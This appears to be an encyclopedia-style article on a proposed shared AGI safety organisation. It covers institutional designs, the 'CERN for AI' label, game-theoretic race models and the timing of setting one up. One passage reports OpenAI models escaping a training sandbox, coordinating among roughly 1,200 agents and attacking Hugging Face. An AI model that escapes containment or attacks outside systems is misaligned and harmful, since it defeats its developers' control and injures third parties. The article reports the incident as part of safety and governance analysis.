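# A shared AGI safety organisation set up before deployment: design, funding and mandate

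## What is a shared AGI safety organisation?

A shared AGI safety organisation is a body that AI developers, governments or both set up jointly before anyone deploys artificial general intelligence (AGI). Its purpose is to develop safety methods for AGI and get them used. Researchers, company heads and officials have proposed versions since the mid-2010s, under many different names. As of late 2026, nobody had set up one that did all of this, though developers and governments were running or planning several bodies that would do part of it.

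AGI means AI that can do essentially all the cognitive work people can do, though definitions vary. The host of a World Economic Forum podcast with the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic described it as "smarter than humans at just about everything", which is a higher bar than matching them. Kahn (2026), in *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*, reported that some of the field's best-known figures still disagreed in January 2026 about when AGI would arrive. The definition of the organisation above requires only that it be set up before AGI, whenever that arrives.

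A frontier developer is a company or state project that trains the most capable AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the usual examples, and most of their rivals are American or Chinese. Engineers at these companies train a model on a great deal of data, rather than writing its behaviour line by line, and then find out what it does. As a result, a model can end up pursuing goals its developers never intended. Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue the goals its developers or users intend. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves, such as whether it will help a user make a nerve agent. A safety method is any technique that makes a system less likely to cause serious harm, or that shows how likely it is to do so. Alignment training and evaluations are both safety methods.

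Deployment means putting a model to use, including inside the developer's own company. A developer can use a new model for its own coding and research well before customers see it, so an organisation that opened on the day of public release would already be late.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is an example of a safety method that moved from research into a product. In 2017 researchers at the rival laboratories OpenAI and DeepMind jointly published a way to train a system towards a goal that nobody could write down as a formula. People watched pairs of short clips of a simulated robot and picked the clip closer to what they wanted. A second model learned to predict their choices, and the robot was trained to behave in ways the model predicted they would prefer. About 900 comparisons were enough to teach it a backflip. OpenAI later applied the procedure to language models, with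 people ranking written answers instead of comparing clips. In January 2022 it made the resulting InstructGPT models the default for its business customers. ChatGPT, released that November, was trained in much the same way.

The method took under five years to reach business customers and a little over five to reach the general public. No regulator had to insist on it, because models trained this way were also more useful and easier to sell. Developers have no such incentive to adopt a method that only adds cost or delay, so the definition includes getting methods used as well as developing them. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) makes a similar distinction when it matches eight possible functions of international bodies against the goals each might serve. For safe development and use, it gives safety research only a "maybe", but gives a "yes"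 both to setting standards and to helping developers implement them.

The definition also excludes a safety team inside one company and a testing institute set up by one government, because each has a single founder. A scholarly association that only publishes research has several founders but does only half the task, so it does not qualify either.

### Four kinds of body

People who call for a joint institution for AI safety may have any of four things in mind, and the differences are large.

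A joint safety laboratory does research. Chatham House, the London policy institute, suggested that one would need its own computing facilities, staff to handle relations with companies and states, and privileged access to the leading developers' models and training data. It would produce things that profit-driven companies may undersupply, such as tests of how robust a model is, tools for auditors, and datasets for detecting harmful bias. The AI Safety Project that Ho and colleagues outlined is a body of this kind. A laboratory has no power over anyone, and it would probably not own the most capable models, so it would depend on the companies for access to the systems it is meant to make safe.

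A standards and testing body writes requirements and checks models against them. The example most often cited in 2026 was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit organisation that most American securities brokers must join. FINRA writes rules for its members, examines them and fines those that break the rules. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, supervises it. A body like this needs safety methods to decide what to require and how to test for it, but it can use methods developed elsewhere.

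An inspectorate verifies that states or companies are keeping to limits. The usual model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states do not divert nuclear material from civilian use to weapons. The Future of Life Institute (2024), an American advocacy group, published a proposal for an international agency to monitor computing power. Only countries that signed a verifiable commitment to safe practices could build up large amounts of it, and the sanction would be restrictions on chip imports. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) goes further, proposing a treaty, also with verification, to hold off AI far beyond human ability. The paper acknowledges that verification could leak sensitive information and that the United States would give up its lead. An inspectorate and a standards body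 both check compliance, so people confuse them. But brokers join a standards body such as FINRA and have a say in its rules, whereas an inspectorate must assume that those it inspects may be cheating.

A joint project to build AGI would replace some or all of the competing efforts. Miles Brundage, in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, argues for merging frontier AI efforts into a single project that is highly secure, safe and transparent. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a more gradual route to a partnership between the United States and its allies, which would start with a pilot, scale up investment depending on the results, and only then merge in the remaining projects. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) instead proposes that "bridge powers", countries with real strengths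 in AI that trail the two leaders, pool their resources, and argues that they could feasibly produce frontier models.

The shared safety organisation as defined here is closest to the joint laboratory, with enough of the standards body added to get its methods adopted. Other proposals combine the kinds differently. Ho and colleagues put standards and possible monitoring into one organisation and left research to another. In the Future of Life Institute's scheme, a joint project would train the frontier models and the inspectorate would supervise their release to members. In practice, the four kinds differ in how much a developer would have to give up. A laboratory needs access to the developer's models and perhaps some of its best researchers. A standards body can delay a product. Inspectors need to see inside data centres, and a joint project, in its full form, would absorb the developer's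 core business.

### One label, several institutions

Much of the confusion comes from the phrase "CERN for AI". CERN is the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, which a group of governments founded in 1954 to build machines that none of them could afford alone. The comparison is attractive because CERN is popular, peaceful and successful, but it is not very exact. Chatham House points out that CERN has concentrated on fundamental science rather than technical standards or benchmarks. CERN also doesn't need permission from private competitors to study the most powerful accelerators.

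The Simon Institute, a Geneva think tank, catalogued 14 prominent proposals and three existing projects that have used the label. It found that the label covers at least four different institutions: a publicly funded counterweight to commercial laboratories, an international safety institute that tests models, a way to secure computing power for Europe, and a joint project to build frontier models. Only the testing institute is primarily a safety body. The publicly funded counterweight might do safety research or just general AI research, and securing computing power for Europe is industrial policy.

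The proposals support the catalogue, using "CERN for AI" for different projects. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who says he first called for a CERN for AI in 2017, wrote in October 2023 that he still favoured one for AI safety. CLAIRE, the European research network that published *CERN for AI*, has used the phrase since 2018 for publicly owned infrastructure, research and "pre-competitive development". *CERN for AI* by the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, presents the idea as a way for Europe to build its own frontier models and catch up with the United States and China. Brundage uses the phrase for his merged project, and the Future of Life Institute uses it for a single facility that would house all frontier training runs.

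Even Europeans who want the same sort of institution disagree about what counts as "a CERN for AI". In Science|Business' *The European Commission is playing with words*, critics complained that none of the Commission's initiatives followed the CERN model, which they identified with a founding treaty and independence from industry, single nations and the Commission itself. Holger Hoos and Morten Irgens, in CESAER's *Europe needs a pan-European research centre for artificial intelligence* (2026), likewise warned against diluting or repackaging the concept. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP) held a debate on the subject, where one question was whether the goal was a central facility, a distributed network or a funding mechanism. An endorsement of "a CERN for AI" is therefore weak evidence of support for a shared safety organisation unless it is clear which institution the endorser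 meant.

### From Bostrom to the company plans of 2026

The idea of rivals working together on AGI is older than the term "shared AGI safety organisation". Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* argued that collaboration would reduce the pressure to skimp on safety. OpenAI's 2018 charter promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, a careful project that came close to AGI first, but neither text set out a plan for an institution.

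Detailed plans came in 2023, the year after ChatGPT's release. Ho and colleagues published their four institutional models that July. Several of them worked at Google DeepMind or OpenAI, companies that would have to give the proposed joint laboratory access to their models. Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), which would have the exclusive right to build the most advanced systems.

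In October 2023, shortly before the first international summit on AI safety opened in Britain, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, publicly compared the risks of AI to climate change. DailyAI's *DeepMind’s CEO draws comparison between AI risks and the climate crisis* (2023) quotes him as saying, "We can’t afford the same delay with AI." According to International Business Times UK's *Google DeepMind Chief Believes AI Risk Is Similar To Climate Crisis*, he wanted international bodies resembling CERN and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses research for governments. At the time, he meant the CERN-like body to be a laboratory for safety research.

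By January 2026 Hassabis was using the comparison for a larger project, a joint effort to reach AGI. At the World Economic Forum in Davos, Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked him whether he would support a pause in building bigger models if every other major company agreed to one. "I think so," he answered, and described an international CERN equivalent in which the best minds, including philosophers, economists and social scientists, would "do the final steps in a very rigorous scientific way". He added that a pause by one company, one country or even the whole West would be no use without worldwide agreement on at least minimum standards. The journalist Robert Wright, whose account of the exchange appears in *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026), thought the offer was easy to make, since nobody expected the other companies to agree soon. That seems fair about the pause, but it doesn't settle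 whether a joint body with a smaller task could start without everyone.

The plans that companies put forward later in 2026 were American and for smaller tasks, and the discussion shifted from shared research to shared rules. On 2 June, the day after a White House executive order on AI, OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal framework. Khan's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), written for the Institute for Security and Technology, examines it provision by provision. In July, Hassabis called for a US-led standards body that would vet frontier models before release (Constantin, 2026, *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*). Nine days later, *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, a Council on Foreign Relations article by three policy specialists, judged that the industry and the administration could soon converge on such a regulator. On 15 September, OpenAI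 said it was working with Anthropic and Google to create one, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

### Who favours which

Which design a group prefers depends partly on its own position. The leading companies have put their practical effort into a standards and testing body, which would let them stay in business and, if it resembles FINRA, help write the rules. Backers of a joint laboratory tend to be scientists or public officials with an interest in research outside the companies. Chatham House names Marcus, Hoos and Ian Hogarth, the chair of Britain's AI Safety Institute, who stressed the value of a controlled setting free of the profit motive. European think tanks and research networks lean towards shared infrastructure or a joint development project, for reasons that include safety, economic growth and independence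 from American suppliers.

Campaigners who expect catastrophic risks within a few years mostly want treaty limits and an inspectorate, and some of them regard any CERN for AI as a distraction. They argue that what is missing is enforcement and political will, which more research will not supply, and that a new public laboratory would trail the companies by two or three generations of models and change nobody's incentives. This is a strong argument against a laboratory that only publishes, but a weaker one against an organisation that also has some means of getting its methods adopted. Inspectors would also need reliable evaluations to determine whether a model had exceeded a limit.

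Hassabis has at various times spoken in favour of all four kinds of body, including an equivalent of the IAEA. Sam Altman of OpenAI has also called for an agency like the IAEA, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic has said he could imagine a worldwide treaty with enforcement. But the body their three companies were working on in September 2026 followed a Wall Street model.

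## Why would competing developers need a shared body for safety?

Frontier developers already do their own safety research, so the importance of safety alone does not justify a shared body. Its supporters give two further reasons. The first is that safety knowledge is a public good, so each developer funds less of it than would benefit them all. The second is that developers are in a race, which rewards speed over care. Pooling safety work would help with the shortage of knowledge, but it would do much less about the race unless the members also agreed to limit their speed.

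### Safety knowledge as a public good

A public good is something that everyone can use once it exists, which gives each party a reason to let others pay for it. Suppose a test for deception in AI models would cost $30 million to develop and would be worth $20 million to each of three developers. The test would be worth $60 million to them collectively, but a developer that paid for it alone would lose $10 million, so each would rather wait for another to pay. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that this free-riding leads to systematic underinvestment in safety, even when everyone recognises the collective benefit.

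Exploratory research is especially hard to fund privately because most of the cost comes at the start and much of the benefit goes to others. Governments pay for basic science for the same reasons. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) suggests that safety research is probably in short supply for both reasons. It also suggests that if governments made AI companies insure themselves through a mutual insurer, which its members own, the companies would in effect be buying into a joint venture on safety research.

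Developers also bear only part of the harm their models do. When someone uses an image model to make sexual pictures of a person without consent, the victim bears most of the harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives this example and adds that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace.

Competition doesn't always reduce spending on safety, however. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a supply chain in which several firms build competing products on one company's language model. The competing firms generally spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profit. The company that supplies the language model may spend too little, because it does not receive the full value of its safety work. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which made models easier to sell, fits this pattern. Underspending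 is probably worst on work that customers never notice, such as checking whether a model is hiding its goals.

A developer can stop rivals from free-riding on a safety method by keeping it secret, which avoids the underfunding that free-riding causes. But the rivals must then either pay to duplicate the research or go without the method.

Developers' public promises have not reliably secured resources for safety research. In 2023 OpenAI pledged to use 20% of the computing power it had secured by then for aligning superintelligence, spread over four years (Gan, 2026, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*). The company disbanded the team responsible in 2024, and *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) cites a report that it never kept the commitment. This is only one case, and it doesn't prove that competition was the cause.

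### How a race rewards cutting corners

When developers race, each gains by moving faster, while much of the added danger falls on others. Developers know this, and OpenAI's charter warns of "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) quotes that passage in arguing for joint safety research. Leo Gao, who works at OpenAI, said in July 2026, "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race," according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

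In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by defecting, whatever the other does, though both would be better off cooperating. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum illustrate the argument for racing with two players who get 3 points each if neither races and 2 each if both do. A player who races alone gets 4 and leaves the other with 0. To account for the risks of a race, they then lower the score when both race from 2 to 1. Each player still scores higher by racing, so with these payoffs a shared understanding of the danger would not be enough to stop a race.

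*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a more gradual choice, in which *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team is randomly assigned a capability *c* between 0 and some maximum μ, then picks a safety level *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, wins. Its AI works as intended with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Precautions therefore make a team less likely to win, but reduce the risk to everyone if it does.

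Two other quantities, μ and enmity (*e*), affect how much risk a team will take. When μ is high, skill matters more than risk-taking, so a team gains little by skimping on safety. Enmity measures how much the teams mind losing to each other. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, so at full enmity (*e* = 1) it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

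The researchers looked for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team can improve on by changing only its own. The simplest case is one in which nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*, so the gain is ε*se*/μ. The cost is that the team might have won anyway, with probability 1/*n*, and would now be more likely to cause a disaster, which costs it ε/*n*. The two balance at

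*s* = μ/(*en*),

or at total safety if that figure is above 1. More teams or more enmity mean fewer precautions.

Knowing more about capabilities makes things worse. The table applies the paper's formulas to a few cases, all with μ = 2.

| Teams and enmity | Disaster risk if nobody knows any capability | If each team knows only its own | If everyone knows every team's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
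| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

When all teams know one another's capabilities, the leader can maintain a safety level equal to its lead over the runner-up divided by *e*, the enmity between teams. If it took more care, the runner-up would gain by cutting corners to overtake it. When the two are nearly level, the leader therefore takes almost no precautions. Teams that don't know any team's capabilities, including their own, cannot tell that the race is close, so they don't react to it. This is always the safest case in the model. But where enmity and the importance of skill are both low, full disclosure can be safer than each team knowing only its own capability.

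Armstrong and colleagues suggested building trust, sharing technologies and merging teams into joint projects, which would reduce enmity or the number of competitors. These suggestions support a shared body for its effect on relations between developers. They don't make a case for its research, because in their model teams can only give up safety in order to win, and nobody can invent a better safety method.

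### Gan's model of labs and safety knowledge

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), the economist Li Gan treats safety as knowledge that builds up over time, which is closer to what a shared body would produce. The paper follows several labs through a "takeoff period" that begins with an AI that automates machine learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field.

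Each lab divides its computing power, or compute, among three uses:

*i* + *x* + *s* = 1

Here *i* is the share of compute that serves customers, *x* the share for capability research and *s* the share for safety research. At full speed, these are 45%, 50% and 5%. Total compute doubles every six months, and better models speed up research, so progress accelerates. Cutting *x* from 50% to 25% lengthens the takeoff period from 18 months to only 22.1 months.

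Safety knowledge, *S*, grows at the rate

d*S*/d*t* = σ × *y*(*s*), where *y*(*s*) = 0.5 + 0.5√(*s*/0.05)

The yield, σ, is how much a lab learns in a month when it uses 5% of its compute for safety. Gan sets it at 0.086 units of knowledge, or about 1.03 a year. The learning multiplier, *y*, equals 1 at the 5% share. Half of the learning needs no dedicated compute and the other half has diminishing returns, so quadrupling the safety share makes a lab learn only 1.5 times as fast.

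The hazard, λ, is the monthly rate at which a catastrophe such as loss of control over AI would occur:

λ = [*h*(*F*) + *k*(*F*) × d*F*/d*t*] × *e*^(−*S*)

*F* is the level of capability, and *e* here is the mathematical constant, about 2.718. *h*(*F*) is the danger of having a model of that capability in use, which lasts as long as the model does. The other term is the danger of training a stronger model, which rises with the pace of progress, d*F*/d*t*. Safety knowledge reduces both dangers. A year of learning multiplies all later hazard by *e*^(−1.03), or about 0.36. A lab that slows down therefore spends more months exposed to the danger at each level of capability, but it reaches each level knowing more about safety.

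Three labs then compete for a commercial prize, and a one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5. A catastrophe at any lab destroys what all three have at stake. Each lab gets the full advantage of its own speed but counts only a third of the danger that speed adds. It will therefore accept another month's delay only if that lowers cumulative hazard (the monthly hazard added up over the takeoff period) by at least 0.083. If the labs chose one pace to maximise their joint payoff, they would accept the delay for a reduction of 0.0025.

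The racing labs finish in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule limiting every lab's capability research, the takeoff period lasts 69 months and the chance falls to about 6%. The labs achieve this by cutting capability research to 0.06% of compute. If the rule could delay them by at most 12 months, the chance of catastrophe would be 47%.

Making every lab spend more on safety helps much less while they are still racing:

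| Share of compute on safety | Chance of catastrophe when labs race | Under a common rule |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 75.0% | 5.8% |
| 10% | 67.5% | 5.0% |
| 25% | 53.6% | 4.1% |

Extra safety makes speed less dangerous, so the racing labs in the model move faster. When they must spend 25% on safety, they put the other 75% into capability research and stop serving customers. Real companies could not do that for long because they need revenue, which the model leaves out. The model may therefore overstate how much the added speed offsets the safety gain.

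None of these figures is a forecast. The 18 months and the 75% are inputs that Gan took from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then adjusted the reward for arriving early until three labs would choose to spend 50% of their compute on capability research, so the model provides no evidence that real labs race at that speed. Its results are the 69 months and how the risk changes under different conditions. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, a common rule lowers it by 21 percentage points, to 3.8%, instead of by 69 points.

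The calibration also fails under some assumptions, where no reward for arriving early would make three labs choose the 50% share. This happens when the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months, or when the full-speed chance of catastrophe is below about 11.8%. It also happens if a year's pause at the start would leave the chance of catastrophe above about 49%, or if more than about 79% of the danger comes from models already in use. Labs may still race in these cases. With a takeoff period of 9 or 12 months and the original reward, for example, they put 95% of their compute into capability research.

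The 11.8% limit is the most awkward because it is above the median estimates of 5% to 10% in the surveys of AI researchers that Gan cites. Gan answers that a probability that assumes a full-speed takeoff should be higher than one that doesn't. That is reasonable, but a reader who thinks the probability is below 11.8% even at full speed cannot use these numbers.

### What pooling safety work would achieve

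Gan does not model a shared safety body. The following calculation extends the equations to one and is not in Gan's paper.

Suppose the three labs each devote 5% of their compute to safety, never duplicate each other's work and share all their results immediately. Each lab then has the results of three times as much safety work without using any more compute, as though its share had risen from 5% to 15%. The learning multiplier becomes 0.5 + 0.5√3, or about 1.37. A year's learning rises from 1.03 units to 1.41, so it multiplies later hazard by about 0.24 instead of 0.36.

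Racing labs would undo part of this gain by speeding up. Gan tested what happens when safety research is more productive, which has the same effect in the equations as pooling. When learning is 1.25 times as fast, the racing labs' chance of catastrophe is 66.1%, and when it is 1.5 times as fast, the chance is 59.1%. Pooling falls between the two, at roughly 63%, but would have given about 57% if the labs had not sped up in response. A common rule without pooling gives 5.8%, and adding pooling would lower that to between 4.3% and 4.9%. Pooling is worth having, but in this model it cannot replace limits on speed.

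The example also makes assumptions that favour pooling. If the labs' work overlapped so much that together they produced only twice what one lab does, the multiplier would be 1.21 and 0.29 of the hazard would remain after a year's learning. Some methods might not transfer between companies' models. Gan's companion paper notes that legitimate safety research can also advance capability, in which case sharing it would speed up every lab's progress.

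Pooling also makes free-riding more tempting. A lab working alone that stopped spending compute on safety would learn half as fast. A member of the pool that did the same would still receive the other two labs' work, and would learn only about 12% more slowly. A shared body therefore needs some way to set what each member contributes, rather than leaving the amount up to them.

In Gan's model, one lab's restraint would not end the race. If one lab alone slowed to the pace of the common rule, its rivals would cut capability research only from 50% of compute to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 57%. This reduction is about a quarter of what the rule achieves when it binds every lab. Voluntary promises that don't limit speed, such as the White House Accord of September 2026, do not slow the race in the model.

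Sharing capability research slows it. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and the labs would choose the same pace as under a common rule. In practice, labs publish late and keep some research private, and foreign rivals would also read the findings.

### Should rivals know how far ahead the others are?

In Gan's model, each lab picks a speed and keeps to it, so none can respond when another speeds up. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can change speed at any moment. A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research, rises at a steady rate *g*, while the firms' top speed is 1. Whenever the more advanced firm is above the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. A firm's profits grow with its own capability at a rate α and shrink with its rival's at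 a rate β.

In the simplest version, the disaster rate is constant above the threshold. If that rate is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), the firms cannot keep to a safe pace. If it is above (1 − *g*)α, constant racing is no longer an equilibrium, but pacing is. Between the two values, either can happen. Both firms would prefer pacing in this range, but neither can bring it about alone, because a firm that slows down while its rival keeps racing only gives up the lead. An organisation that helps developers coordinate could be most useful in this range.

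Better safety research also helps in this model. With α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1, so at a disaster rate of 0.9 the firms might race or pace. If safety research were 50% faster, the cutoffs would drop to 0.25 and 0.5, and constant racing would no longer be an equilibrium at that disaster rate. Gan's labs, by contrast, responded to better safety research by going faster. The results differ partly because Fudenberg and Koh's firms can watch each other and adjust.

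Hidden capabilities weaken this restraint. Fudenberg and Koh add a lag, *L*, between building a model and deploying it, during which the rival cannot see it. A firm that secretly races for that long gains a lead of *L*(1 − *g*) before the other can react. At intermediate levels of risk, pacing then survives only if the lag is short enough. They suggest that an evaluator working inside each company, such as the research organisation METR, could shorten or remove the lag by revealing internal progress. But in their earlier *Racing to Ruin* (2026), competition pushed the frontier up to a threshold even when each firm could see everything the other did, and pushed it further when information travelled more slowly.

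Armstrong and colleagues found that knowledge of rivals' capabilities usually raised the danger, but their teams choose a safety level only once, so a team that learns its rivals are strong can respond only by reducing safety. In Fudenberg and Koh's newer model, firms can punish a cheat later, which gives each firm a reason not to cheat. Real developers release AI systems repeatedly and react to one another, so the newer model seems closer to their situation. A shared body would probably do more good by making its members' internal progress visible than by hiding it, as long as members can respond to what they learn.

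A safety warning can reveal a lab's progress to its competitors. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. The announcement helped defenders, but it also showed competitors what Anthropic had built. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a lab that can prove a danger exists and a rival that may speed up when it hears of the danger. In the model, the most advanced labs have the most to lose if a rival speeds up, so they withhold warnings more often. Adding a confidential channel can make the rival much less likely to speed up after each public warning.

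Warnings are still worth encouraging. In Ding's model, a lab's voluntary warnings lower the risk of a shared accident, even when they lead a rival to speed up, as long as preventing the accident is the lab's only reason to warn. Outside rewards for reporting can reverse this, because a lab may then issue warnings that do more to speed up its rival than to prevent an accident. A shared body that wants early warnings should offer its members a confidential channel and be careful about paying for reports.

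### Does safety research need the frontier to keep moving?

Some supporters of racing doubt that slowing frontier AI development would help alignment. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose racing, describe the argument before answering it. Researchers need to study powerful models because results from weaker ones may not carry over. Powerful models can also do alignment research themselves, and in 2023 OpenAI planned to build an automated alignment researcher. If safety progress depends on capability progress in these ways, slowing capability progress would also slow safety progress.

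They reply that racing leaves less time at each level of capability. If racing makes AI develop twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study and use each generation of models, so they reach every later level knowing less. Competition also draws people and AI labour away from safety work. And an evaluation that finds a danger is of little use to a developer under too much competitive pressure to stop. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, add that a race between the United States and China would make it much harder for the two to cooperate on essential safety research.

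The reply is convincing about the direction of the effect, but not about its size. If most useful research requires the strongest models, extra months with weaker ones add little. Gan's equation allows the safety yield, σ, to change with capability, but the calibration keeps it constant. The 69-month result therefore assumes that a month of safety research is as productive at the start of the takeoff period as at the end. If labs learned nothing during a delay, waiting would only prolong their exposure, and even a common rule would not slow them down.

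The objection is stronger against long early delays than against a shared safety body. If the newest models are both the best subjects for alignment research and the best researchers, the body would need to work with its members' newest models, including unreleased ones.

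## Why set it up before AGI is deployed?

Supporters want a shared safety organisation running before anyone deploys AGI because fair terms are easier to agree on while nobody knows who will win, because organisations take years to build, and because safety methods have to exist before the systems that need them. Critics reply that early founders would have to guess which methods will matter and might lock in bad terms. The time available to set up the organisation depends on what counts as deployment.

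### What "before deployment" means

A model can do harm before its developer even uses it internally. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had broken out of a sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep them off the internet, and had attacked another company. The following account comes from Not For Private Gain (2026), an advocacy group critical of OpenAI's restructuring. Models in training had found a way onto the internet about two months earlier, and by 12 May OpenAI's agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) were exchanging messages on an improvised board. Roughly 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another then shared more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI took a week to realise that its models were responsible.

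This happened during training and testing, so even a definition of deployment that includes internal use might not cover it. OpenAI's rules differ in how far they cover internal use. Its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to decide when a model is safe to release, also covers models in internal use. Its Frontier Governance Framework, published in May 2026 to comply with Californian and European rules, mostly covers models that outsiders can use. Only this narrower framework has legal force, since OpenAI faces penalties in California if it breaks it.

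A safer deadline is the start of training for any model that could be dangerous while its developer is still testing it. The deadline recurs with every generation of models, and a shared body would need people working inside the developers by then. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the company began letting four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, work on its premises in November 2026 to assess its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. A shared body would need similar access at every member developer.

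### Agreeing before anyone knows who will lead

People who choose rules without knowing their own future position cannot tailor them to suit themselves. The philosopher John Rawls called this choosing behind a veil of ignorance. Nick Bostrom applied the idea to AI in the chapter on collaboration in *Superintelligence*. According to the reading-group notes *Superintelligence 28*, the argument is that developers should start collaborating early, while they don't know who will gain most from it, but that this is hard because few people yet see the project as important.

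Suppose two developers, A and B, are racing for a prize worth 100, with a 30% chance of a disaster that leaves both with nothing. If each is equally likely to win, each expects 0.5 × 0.7 × 100 = 35. If they instead set up a joint organisation that cuts the chance of disaster to 10%, and agree to split the prize equally, each expects 0.5 × 0.9 × 100 = 45.

| A's chance of winning | Racing is worth, to A | Racing is worth, to B | The equal deal is worth, to each |
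|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 35 | 35 | 45 |
| 60% | 42 | 28 | 45 |
| 80% | 56 | 14 | 45 |

A and B would both sign an equal split at even odds, but A refuses that split once its chance of winning passes about 64%. A different deal is still possible, because cooperation leaves them 20 points better off in total whatever the odds. With an 80% chance of winning, A would accept any share of the prize above about 62%, and B would accept any share above about 16%. In this example, waiting loses B its equal share but still leaves room for an agreement.

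The parties lose more by waiting if they dislike risk. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) gives an example in which the United States and China compete for control of future resources. The winner would get 10,000 units and the loser 1, or they could agree to take 5,000 each. Both care about the order of magnitude of what they get, so going from 10 units to 100 is worth as much to them as going from 100 to 1,000. At even odds, the gamble is worth the same to each of them as a guaranteed 100 units. Both would accept an equal split if each side's chance of winning were between roughly 8% and 92%.

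However, the gain from a deal shrinks as the winner becomes clearer. At even odds, each side would accept 100 units in place of the gamble, so a deal would gain 9,800 of the 10,000 units. If one side had a 95% chance of winning, it would need about 6,300 units to give up the gamble, and the gain would fall to about 3,700. Very risk-averse parties can therefore agree on equal terms until quite late, though they lose by waiting. Companies that care mainly about expected profit lose less in total by waiting, but even a modest lead would make the leader unwilling to accept equal terms. In either example, a country with a 2% chance of winning is too late to get an equal split.

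The leader must also keep to the agreement once it knows it is ahead. Forethought accepts that a power confident of taking most of the resources would have a strong reason to defect, and that sanctions and reputation would no longer deter it. One remedy it considers is for both sides to grow in step and monitor each other, so that no single breach could be decisive. It is unsure whether enforcement would work, but is more hopeful than not. A shared safety organisation would require its members to give up much less than half of future resources. They would keep their products and profits, which makes defection less tempting but also makes it less important to agree before anyone leads.

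Bostrom himself suggested a principle for the early stage, without an organisation. Under his common good principle, anyone who develops superintelligence should do so only to benefit all of humanity, guided by widely shared ethical ideals. Companies could still make ordinary profits; for example, a company might keep everything up to a trillion dollars a year and distribute only the excess. A company gives up almost nothing by endorsing the principle while superintelligence is far off, so early agreement is easy, but an endorsement is weak evidence of what the company would do later.

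### How long it takes to build an organisation

| Body | Proposal | Founding | Start of main work |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERN | December 1949 | September 1954 | First accelerator in 1957 |
| IAEA | December 1953 | July 1957 | Comprehensive inspections from the early 1970s |
| Britain's AI Safety Institute | April 2023, as a taskforce | November 2023 | First published test results in May 2024 |

The two bodies that needed treaties took about four or five years to open, and longer to do the work they are now known for. The British institute took about a year in all, but it was backed by a single government and needed no treaty. An organisation founded by a few companies could probably open nearly as fast as the British institute. One that needed the consent of many governments could easily open too late if AGI arrived within a few years.

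Legal protection also takes time to obtain. In September 2026 four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging that the companies had agreed to slow AI development. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reported that the complaint drew on the companies' public statements. Dario Amodei had written that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver, and Sam Altman had said that OpenAI would not wait for one. Companies that wait until an emergency to seek legal protection may have to delay their response or risk a lawsuit.

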